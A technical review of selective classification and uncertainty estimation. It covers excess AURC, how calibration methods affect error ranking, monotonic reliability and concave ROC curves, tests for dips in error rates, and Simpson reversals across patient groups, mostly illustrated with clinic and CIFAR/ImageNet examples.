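Rabanser and Papernot compare a ranking with a perfect ordering, which puts every input the classifier gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap Δ(c) is this accuracy minus the actual score's accuracy at the same coverage. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

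Now let η(x) be the chance that the classifier's label for input x is correct. The best any score computed from the input can do at coverage c is to answer the inputs with the highest η. Adding and subtracting the accuracy of that choice splits the gap exactly:

Δ(c) = [perfect(c) − best(c)] + [best(c) − actual(c)]

Here best(c) is the average of η over the share c of inputs where η is highest, and actual(c) is the average of η over the inputs the score selects. No input-based score can remove the difference between perfect and best. The difference between best and actual is the ranking regret, the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong inputs to answer.

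Suppose that half of a clinic's photographs are sharp and half are blurred, and that a classifier has a 95% chance of labeling a sharp one correctly and a 65% chance for a blurred one. Its overall accuracy is 0.80. At a coverage of 0.5, a perfect ordering would select only correctly labeled photographs, for an accuracy of 1. The best score based on the images would select all the sharp photographs and reach 0.95, because the images contain no information about which 5% will be wrong. If a fifth of the photographs selected by the actual score are blurred, its accuracy is 0.89. Of the 0.11 gap from perfect ordering, no score could remove 0.05, and the other 0.06 is ranking regret. A strictly increasing recalibration selects the same photographs, so it changes neither part.

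Both parts assume a fixed classifier. A better network could raise η for the blurred photographs, and a second photograph of the same lesion could give the clinic information missing from the first.

Rabanser and Papernot use this identity to derive an upper bound on the gap that adds the noise in the labels, the classifier's distance from the ideal classifier, and the ranking regret. The bound is false as printed. Suppose every input has a 0.2 chance that its true label is 1, and the classifier always answers 1. At any coverage up to 0.2, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.2, so the gap is 0.8, but the three terms are 0.2, 0 and 0. The distance from the ideal classifier should not be 0, because the ideal classifier would answer 0 and be right 80% of the time. The bound holds if we measure that distance as the difference in accuracy, which is 0.6 here,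 and average both it and the noise over the inputs with the highest η. The experiments don't depend on the bound, since they measure the gap directly.

### What happened on CIFAR-100

The main comparison in these experiments uses three networks of different sizes and four ways to obtain a confidence. The first two are the highest probability and the same probability after temperature scaling. The third, self-adaptive training, gives the network an extra class for abstaining and, starting halfway through training, replaces the labels of uncertain training examples. The fourth is an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks. Rabanser gives the full figures, which are averages over five runs.

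| Network | Measure | Plain | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
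| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Self-adaptive training on the same network had more than ten times the ECE of temperature scaling, but it ranked errors somewhat better. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore favor temperature scaling, which left the larger gap.

The temperature scaling result is the easiest in the table to interpret, because the method doesn't change any predicted labels and so can't change accuracy. Self-adaptive training and ensembles do change accuracy, and excess AURC is sensitive to it. An ensemble that makes fewer mistakes will tend to have a smaller excess AURC even if it ranks its mistakes no better. *Towards better selective classification* raises the same concern about specially designed selective classifiers. It attributes their advantage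 to better classification rather than to their added selection mechanisms, and gets better results by selecting on the classifier's ordinary scores. The drop from 0.086 to 0.065 is good evidence that an ensemble makes a better selective classifier, but weaker evidence that its uncertainty scores are better.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions. They used its probability for the first token of the answer as its confidence. Temperature scaling lowered ECE without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. They also split one of the tests, MMLU, by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. Excess AURC was 0.107 over the whole test, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. Some of that difference must come from accuracy,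 but it is consistent with ambiguity enlarging the part of the gap that no score can remove.

Error ranking can worsen again if the data change after the developer has finished. Excess AURC was about 0.004 on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 0.106 on images with the most severe of five levels of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. No strictly increasing recalibration could lower the second figure, however well a developer fits it to the corrupted images.

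### Training methods that flatten confidence

Some methods try to improve calibration during training instead of afterwards. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a value such as 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. All three methods discourage extreme confidence and have a reputation for improving calibration.

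In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful when the resulting confidences are used to detect errors. The table gives part of their results for a 110-layer network. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong predictions that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the correct ones. Besides the methods above, the table includes a penalty on large logits and CS-KD, which penalises differences between the outputs for images of the same class.

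| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-10 | Errors accepted, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Errors accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.0099 | 45.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 0.0107 | 45.9% | 84.2% | 66.6% |
| Logit penalty | 87.2% | 0.0142 | 45.7% | 82.7% | 65.8% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 0.0151 | 41.2% | 84.0% | 63.7% |
| CS-KD | 85.9% | 0.0180 | 44.0% | 84.0% | 66.2% |
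| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 0.0245 | 44.8% | 82.9% | 63.9% |

Label smoothing harmed error ranking most on CIFAR-10, and it also lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 points in three other networks. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the worse ranking, because the classifier's error rate was about 6% both with and without label smoothing. This rate is inferred from the area for a perfect ordering (AURC minus excess AURC), which was about 0.002 in both cases. Focal loss was close to neutral, so "harmful" is too strong for some of the methods.

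The columns for accepted errors use a threshold lenient enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions. At that threshold, label smoothing let through no more errors than ordinary training, and mixup let through fewer. Both still had a lower AUROC, so they must have let through more errors at stricter thresholds. The harm is therefore concentrated among the most confident predictions, which is the worst place for it if a doctor plans to trust low-uncertainty predictions without checking them. This also explains why AURC, which penalises confident errors most, more than doubled.

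Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to reduced separation between the confidence of correct and wrong predictions. The methods bring average confidence down towards accuracy partly by lowering the confidence of correct predictions, which then overlaps more with that of wrong ones. In the extreme case, this would turn the earlier classifier B, which separates its errors perfectly, into classifier A, which is calibrated but gives every prediction the same confidence.

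In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, the same group (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to methods for recognising inputs from classes that the network has never seen. They found that many of these methods also worsen the detection of ordinary errors, because the network becomes underconfident about familiar images that it classifies correctly.

Lowering confidence on correct answers does not always improve ECE. Rabanser describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest lender trains its model to be unsure about a chosen group of applicants while still predicting correctly for them. The lender can then cite the model's uncertainty to reject these applicants or demand excessive paperwork. A test on credit data targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy in this group stayed at about 94%, but the model's ECE tripled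 from 0.009 to 0.029, which an auditor could use to detect the attack. Mirage and label smoothing both move correct predictions down the ranking by lowering their confidence. This raises ECE when confidence was about right to begin with and reduces it when confidence was too high.

### Does temperature scaling help after all?

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also reports that recalibration methods applied after training, such as temperature scaling, can't improve the detection of errors. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found nearly the opposite when they evaluated 523 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of the classifiers, often by a lot, and also improved selective prediction.

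Much of the conflict disappears when the classifiers are divided by their fitted temperature. Those that gained AUROC tended to have a temperature below 1, meaning they had been underconfident, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose AUROC. Conventionally trained networks on CIFAR, like Zhu and colleagues' baselines, are typically overconfident and need a temperature above 1, so the two sets of results agree for the kind of network that both include.

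The number of classes also matters. With 1,000 classes rather than ten, there are many more low-scoring classes whose combined weight depends on T, so predictions have more room to change rank. This may be why temperature scaling made little difference in the CIFAR-100 experiments but a large one on ImageNet. It also counts against the claim that swaps involve only a vanishingly small share of inputs.

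It is less certain why lower temperatures should help. Lowering T shifts weight from the many distant classes to the nearest rival. If a network has learned to spread some probability over all classes regardless of the image, as label smoothing trains it to do, that spread carries no information about whether the label is right, and sharpening the probabilities removes some of it. On this account, temperature scaling on ImageNet partly undoes the damage that flattening does during training, and the two groups of studies have measured the same effect, one by reducing the flattening and the other by adding it. *On selective classification under distribution shift* starts from the related observation that many ImageNet classifiers seem to have a "broken" confidence estimator, and tests ways to repair it without retraining. If such a repair works, the network's outputs already contained the information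 about errors, and the standard confidence formula failed to use it.

The probabilities of the distant classes sometimes help detect errors. In experiments by Chau and colleagues, entropy, which uses the whole list of probabilities, detected errors better than the second-highest probability alone on CIFAR-100, but far worse on Caltech-101. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower temperature will improve the ranking, but can check by trying temperatures on held-out data, which requires no retraining. The temperature with the best AUROC may differ from the one with the lowest log loss, in which case the developer can use the first to rank cases and the second to state probabilities.

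Temperature scaling doesn't always improve calibration. Galil and colleagues found that it raised the ECE of some models. They explain that the fitting procedure minimises log loss, and lowering log loss doesn't always lower ECE. Minimising ECE directly could produce trivial solutions, such as giving every prediction a confidence equal to the overall accuracy.

### Improving both at once

Across the 523 models, Galil and colleagues found that those that ranked errors better (higher AUROC) tended to be better calibrated (lower ECE), with a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE. But the relation depended on the design of the network, so a developer can't assume that a pattern seen in one family holds in another. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, a long-established family of image classifiers. Among 28 models of a newer family called XCiT, it was +0.76, so the models that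 ranked errors better tended to be worse calibrated.

Of the training methods Galil and colleagues compared, knowledge distillation most improved both AUROC and ECE. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, as well as the correct labels. In pairs of models with the same design and otherwise identical training, distillation almost always raised AUROC. It also improved ECE more than the alternatives did, including training on much larger datasets. Students improved even when the teacher was much worse than they were on both measures. Nobody has a full explanation for this.

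Zhu and colleagues propose a different method based on flat minima, which are settings of a network's weights at which small changes to the weights barely affect its performance. They reason that if a correct prediction survives such changes, it has a comfortable margin over the other classes, and that a wrong prediction is less likely to survive them. They combine two techniques for finding flat minima and report that this lowers confidence on misclassified images while maintaining it on correctly classified ones, which label smoothing fails to do. The method improved both calibration and error detection, and in the 2024 extension it also did so when some classes were rare or the images had changed.

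Extra computation alone is not enough to improve error ranking. When Galil and colleagues ran Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes per image and used entropy as the uncertainty score, AUROC was consistently lower than with a single pass scored by its highest probability. An ensemble of five separately trained networks did better in the CIFAR-100 experiments, with the smallest gap for every network and a low ECE.

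For a two-class problem such as "malignant or benign", these results suggest that the developer can first choose the training method for its accuracy and ranking, even if it leaves the network overconfident. Temperature scaling can then correct the confidences without lowering AUROC. Starting with a method that gives good calibration but a poor ranking is riskier, because temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking.

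## When the error rate rises steadily with uncertainty

A clinic can have a well-calibrated classifier with a high AUROC and still not know whether a more uncertain prediction is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the clinic sorts 1,000 predictions into three levels of uncertainty and compares the predicted labels with biopsy results.

| Uncertainty | Predictions | Errors | Error rate | Selective risk up to this level |
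|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% |
| Middle | 100 | 40 | 40% | 5.3% |
| High | 100 | 20 | 20% | 6.8% |

The error-detection AUROC is 0.85 and selective risk rises with coverage, but a prediction in the high-uncertainty group is half as likely to be wrong as one in the middle group. If the clinic sends the 100 most uncertain cases to a dermatologist, 48 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, compared with 28 if it sends the middle group instead.

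AUROC stays high because 792 of the 932 correct predictions are at the lowest level, so in most pairs of an error and a correct prediction, the error has the higher uncertainty. Selective risk doesn't show the dip because it averages over all answered cases. It rises whenever the next group's error rate is above the average so far, and the last group's 20% is well above the 5.3% average before it. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against a confidence threshold, where accuracy should improve as the least confident predictions drop out. This classifier would pass, since its accuracy goes from 93.2% to 94.7% to 99%. To see the dip, the clinic has to plot the error rate at each level separately.

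Monotonic reliability excludes such dips, since it requires r(u) ≤ r(v) whenever u < v. (For a continuous score, exceptions with a total probability of zero don't count.) Only the order of the scores matters, so the definition applies equally to probabilities, entropies and variances. It also allows flat stretches. Classifier A from earlier, which gave every prediction a confidence of 0.80, satisfies the definition because its curve is completely flat, although its scores are useless for finding errors. A clinic still needs AUROC or a similar measure to know how strongly uncertainty is related to error.

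### The shape of the ROC curve

The ROC curve contains more information about monotonic reliability than the area under it does. It traces the shares of errors and of correct predictions flagged as the threshold moves down from the highest score. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove a result that, applied to errors, makes three conditions equivalent:

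- The ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right.
- The likelihood ratio f₁(u)/f₀(u) never falls as u rises, where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the scores among wrong and correct predictions.
- The risk curve r(u) never falls as u rises.

The proof is short. Moving the threshold down past u adds errors in proportion to f₁(u) and correct predictions in proportion to f₀(u), so the slope of the curve at that point is the likelihood ratio. High scores are at the left end of the curve, so a slope that never increases to the right is a ratio that never falls as u rises. The second and third conditions are linked by Bayes' rule:

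f₁(u)/f₀(u) = [(1 − q)/q] · r(u)/(1 − r(u))

The overall error rate q is constant, and r/(1 − r) increases with r. Gneiting and Vogel prove the equivalence separately for scores with finitely or countably many levels, where shares of cases replace the densities.

In the three-level example, the slope is 3.4 for the high group, 9.1 for the middle group and 0.14 for the low group. The curve gets steeper after its first segment, so it is not concave. (Readers should be careful with the terminology, because machine-learning authors often call a concave ROC curve "convex" and medical authors call it "proper".)

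A concave ROC curve can't go below the diagonal, so monotonic reliability implies an AUROC of at least 0.5. A lower AUROC means that the risk curve falls somewhere, unless the low value is due to chance. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 for the confidence that Apple's on-device language model states in words. The model nearly always stated a confidence near 99%, and the study treats the 0.47 as no better than chance.

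The equivalence also shows how easily a risk curve can dip. Gneiting and Vogel note that if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, the ROC curve is concave only if the two distributions have the same variance. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) gives an example with one distribution of mean 1 and variance 1, and another of mean 1.5 and variance 6. If the first describes correct predictions and the second describes errors, the errors are more uncertain on average, but they are so spread out that many have very low scores. As uncertainty rises, the error rate therefore falls until the score is just below 1, the mean for correct predictions. Almost half of the correct predictions have scores in that range.

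Isotonic regression removes a dip in the error rate by merging groups. In the three-level example, it merges the middle and high groups into one with a 30% error rate. This replaces the ROC curve with its concave hull, the smallest concave curve on or above it, and raises AUROC from 0.850 to 0.866. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) proves that this hull is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the curve, assuming a monotone likelihood ratio. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) describes it as the best curve obtainable by randomly mixing thresholds. A clinic that trusts its data can instead swap the order of the two groups, which raises AUROC to 0.882.

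### What calibration guarantees

If the top prediction is perfectly calibrated and the uncertainty score u is one minus the confidence, then the error rate at u is r(u) = u, so it rises with every increase in the score. This requires calibration at each level of confidence, which a small binned ECE doesn't establish.

Suppose the confidences in the three-level example are 0.99, 0.72 and 0.68. With five bins of equal width, the last two groups share a bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and the ECE is zero. Ten bins separate these two groups, but the ECE is only 0.024 because together they contain a fifth of the cases.

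A small calibration error does limit how large and how common a dip can be. Take two confidence levels that hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the predictions. Suppose the less confident level has a confidence lower by g but an accuracy higher by d. The gaps between confidence and accuracy at the two levels must then add up to at least d + g, so

true calibration error ≥ min(w₁, w₂) · (d + g)

In the example, this gives 0.1 × (0.20 + 0.04) = 0.024. A true calibration error of 0.01 would rule out a 20-point dip between two groups if each held 5% of the cases, but not if each held 1%.

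This bound needs the true calibration error, and the binned estimate can be smaller. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, prove that computing binned ECE amounts to fitting a line in each bin along which accuracy rises one for one with confidence. Binned ECE therefore assumes that accuracy rises with confidence within each bin, which is what a clinic would want to check. Changing the number of bins can also reverse the ordering of classifiers by binned confidence error, as *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found when comparing 5 bins with 2,000.

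### Calibrated probabilities, misleading score

Even perfect calibration of the whole list of probabilities guarantees a rising risk curve only for a score based on the highest probability. For example, a classifier might produce just two lists, equally often, and be perfectly calibrated on both. Entropy here is in bits (logarithms to base 2).

| Probabilities | Entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
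| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 bit | 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.06 bits | 0.25 |

The predictions with higher entropy are wrong half as often as those with lower entropy. As an uncertainty score, entropy has an AUROC of 0.37 for this classifier, worse than chance, while one minus the highest probability has an AUROC of 0.63. Entropy increases when probability is spread over more classes, but the chance of error depends only on how much probability is outside the top class. This problem can't arise with two classes, but with three, an entropy of exactly 1 bit is compatible with any error rate from about 23% to 50%.

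The variance of an ensemble can mislead in the same way. If five networks all give the predicted class a probability of 0.55, the variance is zero, but a calibrated ensemble would be wrong 45% of the time. If their probabilities range from 0.80 to 1 and average 0.90, the variance is higher, but the error rate would be only 10%.

A theorem in Gruber (2025), *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, might seem to contradict this. Gruber proves that if a classifier's whole list of probabilities is calibrated, then among all inputs with the same predicted entropy h, the entropy of the true classes taken together is at least h. Calibration makes the share of each class among these inputs equal to its average predicted probability. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of the averaged probabilities is at least the average of the individual entropies, which is h.

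Gruber suggests setting a threshold and treating any prediction whose predicted entropy is above it as too uncertain, since the true entropy must then be above it as well. This doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a low score, because the true entropy can be much higher than predicted.

The theorem also doesn't concern the error rate. Both rows of the table satisfy it with equality, and the error rate still falls. The entropy of the true classes can be high even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to "mole" for half of a group of photographs and to "melanoma" for the other half, and is always right. Every predicted entropy is zero, but the true classes in the group are split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit.

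### Telling a dip from chance

Small dips in the risk curve appear in almost any real dataset. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, observe that ROC curves from real data are almost never concave, and they recommend always plotting the concave hull instead. That makes sense for comparing how well two forecasts could discriminate after recalibration. But the hull is always concave, whatever the data, so a clinic that wants to know whether its own risk curve rises steadily should keep the original ROC curve.

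The same caution applies to the reliability diagrams that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) introduced in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its predicted probability. For 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, the conventional diagram changed drastically when the number of bins went from 9 to 10 to 11, and the ten-bin version had a sharp spike. Their version removes the spike by using isotonic regression, which chooses the bins automatically and assumes that the curve never falls. They justify this assumption partly by noting that practitioners routinely dismiss falling estimates as artifacts. With 86 forecasts, practitioners are usually right to do so. But a real dip would appear in such a diagram as a flat segment, so readers could not distinguish it from a real plateau.

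A direct test compares the isotonic fit with an unrestricted one. For the three-level example, the isotonic fit has error rates of 1%, 30% and 30%, and the unrestricted fit has 1%, 40% and 20%. The test statistic, twice the difference in their log-likelihoods, is 9.7. If the two upper groups had the same true error rate, a dip this large would occur in about one in a thousand samples. With only ten predictions in each of those groups and the same observed error rates, the statistic would be 0.97, and a dip this large would occur by chance in about one in six samples.

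When nearly every prediction has its own score, the clinic has to group the scores before looking at the errors. Otherwise, the unrestricted fit matches every outcome and so fits the data better than the isotonic fit, even if the true curve rises. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation under a likelihood ratio order* (2019) cites several tests for ordered likelihood ratios. These tests also test monotonic reliability, by Gneiting and Vogel's equivalence.

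Confidence bands avoid the choice of groups. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, build theirs from every run of consecutive scores:

1. For each run, count the errors and compute an upper and a lower confidence limit for the error rate, made stricter to allow for the number of runs.
2. If the risk curve never falls, the upper limit also holds for every score at or below the start of the run, and the lower limit for every score at or above its end.
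3. At each score, keep the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

If the upper limit is below the lower limit at any point, no rising curve fits the data, and the test rejects monotonicity. Half of the largest gap between the limits where they cross is a lower confidence bound on the size of the largest fall in the error rate.

This method is cautious. In the three-level example, at the 5% level, the lower limit for the middle group is about 27% and the upper limit for the high group is about 33%. Because the lower limit is below the upper limit, the test fails to reject monotonicity, although the direct comparison found strong evidence against it. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 observations. They also simulated curves with a dip in the middle and counted how often the test detected it. The dip sizes in the table follow from their formula for the curves.

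| Size of dip | 2,048 cases | 4,096 cases | 8,192 cases | 16,384 cases | 32,768 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 points | 13% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 points | 1% | 8% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 points | 0% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 89% |

The test almost never rejected a curve that did rise, but with 4,096 cases it missed a 14-point dip more than nine times out of ten. A clinic therefore can't treat a passed test as evidence of monotonic reliability unless the sample was large enough to detect a dip that would matter.

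For two levels fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed at each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing error rates of 40% and 20% takes about 80 cases per level, while distinguishing 1.0% from 1.5% takes about 7,700, with about 77 errors at one level and 116 at the other. So dips are hardest to detect among the most confident predictions, where a screening program might let the classifier decide alone. Ten such levels would require 77,000 cases with known diagnoses, and more if the clinic compared many pairs.

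### Rises and reversals in real data

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that a classifier trained by maximum likelihood should have a concave ROC curve given unlimited data, so its accuracy should never fall as its confidence rises. They attribute exceptions to small samples, differences between training and test data, or training with a different objective. Their estimator of calibration error relies on this assumption, adding bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. They also fitted calibration curves to ten sets of image-classifier outputs and obtained good fits. But they used only families of curves that always rise, so the fits couldn't have revealed a fall in accuracy.

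The birth-weight study in which Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues applied their bands is a better test of the argument. They fitted three models by maximum likelihood to almost 2.9 million US births from 2017, each predicting the probability that a baby would weigh less than 2,500 grams. They then evaluated the models on another million births set aside at random. Only 8.1% of babies weighed that little, so "normal weight" is the more likely label for nearly all births, and for those births the chance of low weight is the chance that the label is wrong.

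The test rejected monotonicity for one model, with a crossing for predicted probabilities between 0.1% and 2.7%, which are among the model's most confident predictions. None of the three explanations seems to apply, as the samples were huge, the split was random and the model used maximum likelihood. The most likely cause is that the model treated the week of gestation as a single continuous variable. Another model differed in sorting the weeks into four categories, which let it capture a nonlinear effect, and its curve passed the test. With a million cases, passing is real evidence of monotonicity. The argument from unlimited data therefore also requires a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Large neural networks may meet this condition more often than simple regressions, but they can also overfit limited data.

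Other studies report rising error rates on much weaker evidence. *A Deep Bayesian Convolutional Spiking Neural Network-based CAD system with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which misclassification usually became more common as uncertainty rose. Its own plots, for medical images, only compare the uncertainty scores of correct and incorrect predictions as two groups, with the incorrect group more uncertain. The three-level classifier would produce the same result despite the dip in its error rate.

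*FakeSpotter* (2026), a tool for detecting viral misinformation, sorts texts into six risk bands and treats the middle two as uncertain. The 29 texts in those two bands had a significantly higher error rate than the 124 in the other four (p = 0.0026). With two levels of uncertainty, monotonic reliability means only that the error rate is higher at the more uncertain level, which the data support. There are too few texts to establish an order among finer levels, since the uncertain bands average about 15 texts each.

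Language models provide clearer examples of reversals. In *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), one baseline prompts a small Llama model to state its confidence when answering questions about social situations. Accuracy was 68.4% in the lowest confidence bin and 65.1% in the highest. Establishing a difference of that size would take about 3,200 answers in each bin, so the reversal may be due to chance. Either way, high stated confidence was no reason to trust an answer more. After the models were trained to express confidence, accuracy corresponded well to the confidence bins.

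In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make monotonicity the main requirement for an uncertainty score. They call a score rank-calibrated if the average quality of the answers falls as uncertainty rises. Their error measure ranks the levels by uncertainty and by actual quality, then averages the differences between each level's two ranks. For the three-level example it is 0.02. The measure reflects how common reversals are but not how harmful they are, because it uses only ranks. It would still be 0.02 if the middle group's error rate were 21% instead of 40%.

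For GPT-3.5-turbo on a trivia test, answer quality did not fall steadily as uncertainty rose under either of the two scores that Huang and colleagues plotted. The fall was closer to steady for the negative log-likelihood of the answer than for a score based on how much several sampled answers differed. Free-text answers can be partly right, so an evaluator who wants an error rate has to choose how closely an answer must match the reference to count as correct. In this test, negative log-likelihood had a lower AUROC than the other scores with a lenient cutoff, but the highest with a strict one. The risk curve also depends on the cutoff, so Huang and colleagues use average quality instead.

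The largest departures from a steady relation come from language models acting as judges. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the response that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates, with about 3,000 cases for each dataset and number of candidates. They set 20 confidence thresholds and measured agreement with people among the cases above each one. They then calculated the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter threshold had lower agreement. This share would be 0 for a steady relation and about 0.5 for a random one. It was between 0.10 and 0.24 with 5 candidates, and between 0.27 and 0.46 with 20.

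These figures use all the cases above a threshold, so they measure selective risk, which can hide a dip but can't create one. If the risk curve never fell, a stricter threshold could lower agreement only by chance. Chance probably contributed at the strictest thresholds, where few cases remain, but it doesn't easily explain why the share rose with the number of candidates for every judge and dataset in the comparison.

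Li and colleagues attribute the problem to dilution, in which spreading probability over more candidates leaves less for each. The loss must be uneven, with some correct choices losing more confidence than some wrong ones, because lowering every confidence by the same factor would preserve their order. In their remedy, the judge first makes a shortlist that should contain the preferred response, then chooses from it, using a confidence based mainly on the margin between the top two candidates. The share of reversed pairs was at most 0.08 for each step.

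## Why the relation can hold in some groups or ranges and fail in others

A risk curve that rises over a whole population can still fall in parts of it. A part can be a group of inputs. For example, a clinic can draw separate risk curves for its photographs by patient age, skin tone or camera. A part can also be a range of scores, such as all predictions with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. Local reliability means that the error rate rises with uncertainty inside the stated group or range, whatever happens outside it.

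If the mix of groups changes as the score rises, that change alone can make the pooled error rate rise or fall. If the mix changes in only part of the range, the pooled curve can dip there even if no group's own curve does.

### A trend that reverses when groups are pooled

Suppose half of a clinic's 2,000 photographs are easy for its classifier and half are hard, perhaps because they are ambiguous or unlike the training data.

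| Photographs | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900, with 45 errors (5%) | 100, with 2 errors (2%) |
| Hard | 100, with 40 errors (40%) | 900, with 270 errors (30%) |
| All | 1,000, with 85 errors (8.5%) | 1,000, with 272 errors (27.2%) |

Across all the photographs, the error rate more than triples as uncertainty rises, but it falls within both the easy group and the hard group. This is a Simpson reversal, and it happens because 90% of the low-uncertainty photographs are easy and 90% of the high-uncertainty ones are hard.

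Write w_g(u) for the share of the photographs at uncertainty level u that belong to group g, and r_g(u) for that group's error rate. The pooled change then splits into two sums:

r(high) − r(low) = Σ w_g(high) · [r_g(high) − r_g(low)] + Σ [w_g(high) − w_g(low)] · r_g(low)

The left-hand sum is the change inside the groups, −9.3 percentage points. The right-hand sum is the effect of the changing mix of groups, +28.0 points. Together they give the pooled rise of 18.7 points.

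The error-detection AUROC is 0.66 for all the photographs, but 0.47 for the easy ones and 0.48 for the hard ones. The score therefore detects hard photographs fairly well, but within each group it is slightly worse than chance at detecting errors. A clinic that can't tell easy photographs from hard ones still has good reason to use the score, because answering only the low-uncertainty half cuts the error rate from 17.9% to 8.5%. If the clinic can tell them apart, it would do better to ignore the score and answer all the easy photographs, which have an error rate of 4.7%.

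Swapping the two columns produces the opposite case. The easy photographs now have a 2% error rate at low uncertainty (100 cases) and 5% at high uncertainty (900 cases), and the hard ones have 30% (900 cases) and 40% (100 cases). The error rate rises with uncertainty in both groups, but the pooled rate falls from 27.2% at low uncertainty to 8.5% at high uncertainty. Researchers who looked only at pooled results would reject a score that is useful to every doctor who knows which group a patient belongs to. This could happen if a classifier is too cautious about easy photographs and too confident about hard ones.

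If each group makes up the same share of the cases at every score, the pooled trend is an average of the groups' trends, so it can't reverse a direction they all share. A reversal is also impossible if all the groups have the same risk curve.

### Who gains when the classifier abstains

Abstaining on uncertain cases lowers the error rate among a group's remaining answers only if the classifier was wrong more often on that group's rejected cases than on its accepted ones. In the first table, the reverse is true for both groups. If the clinic answers only at low uncertainty, the error rate among answered photographs rises from 4.7% to 5% for the easy ones and from 31% to 40% for the hard ones, even though the overall rate halves. The clinic also answers 90% of the easy photographs but only 10% of the hard ones.

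The effect on patients depends on who handles the rejected cases. Suppose a dermatologist takes them and gets 10% of each kind wrong.

| Policy | Errors, easy | Errors, hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers everything | 47 | 310 | 357 |
| Refer the 1,000 high-uncertainty photographs | 55 | 130 | 185 |
| Refer the 1,000 hard photographs | 47 | 100 | 147 |

Referral by uncertainty greatly helps the patients with hard photographs. It slightly harms the others, because it sends 100 easy cases to the dermatologist, who has a 10% error rate, instead of leaving them with the classifier, which has a 2% error rate on easy cases. It also leaves 100 hard photographs with the classifier, which gets 40 of them wrong. Referral by group takes the same amount of the dermatologist's time and avoids both problems.

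A shared threshold can treat groups unequally even when the risk curve rises in every group. Suppose the classifier's labels for older patients are wrong five percentage points more often than the score indicates. A clinic that follows Chow's rule and accepts every label with a score up to 0.25 will accept labels for older patients with up to a 30% chance of error. The Mirage attack on loan applicants deliberately exploits a shared threshold.

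### Calibration errors that cancel

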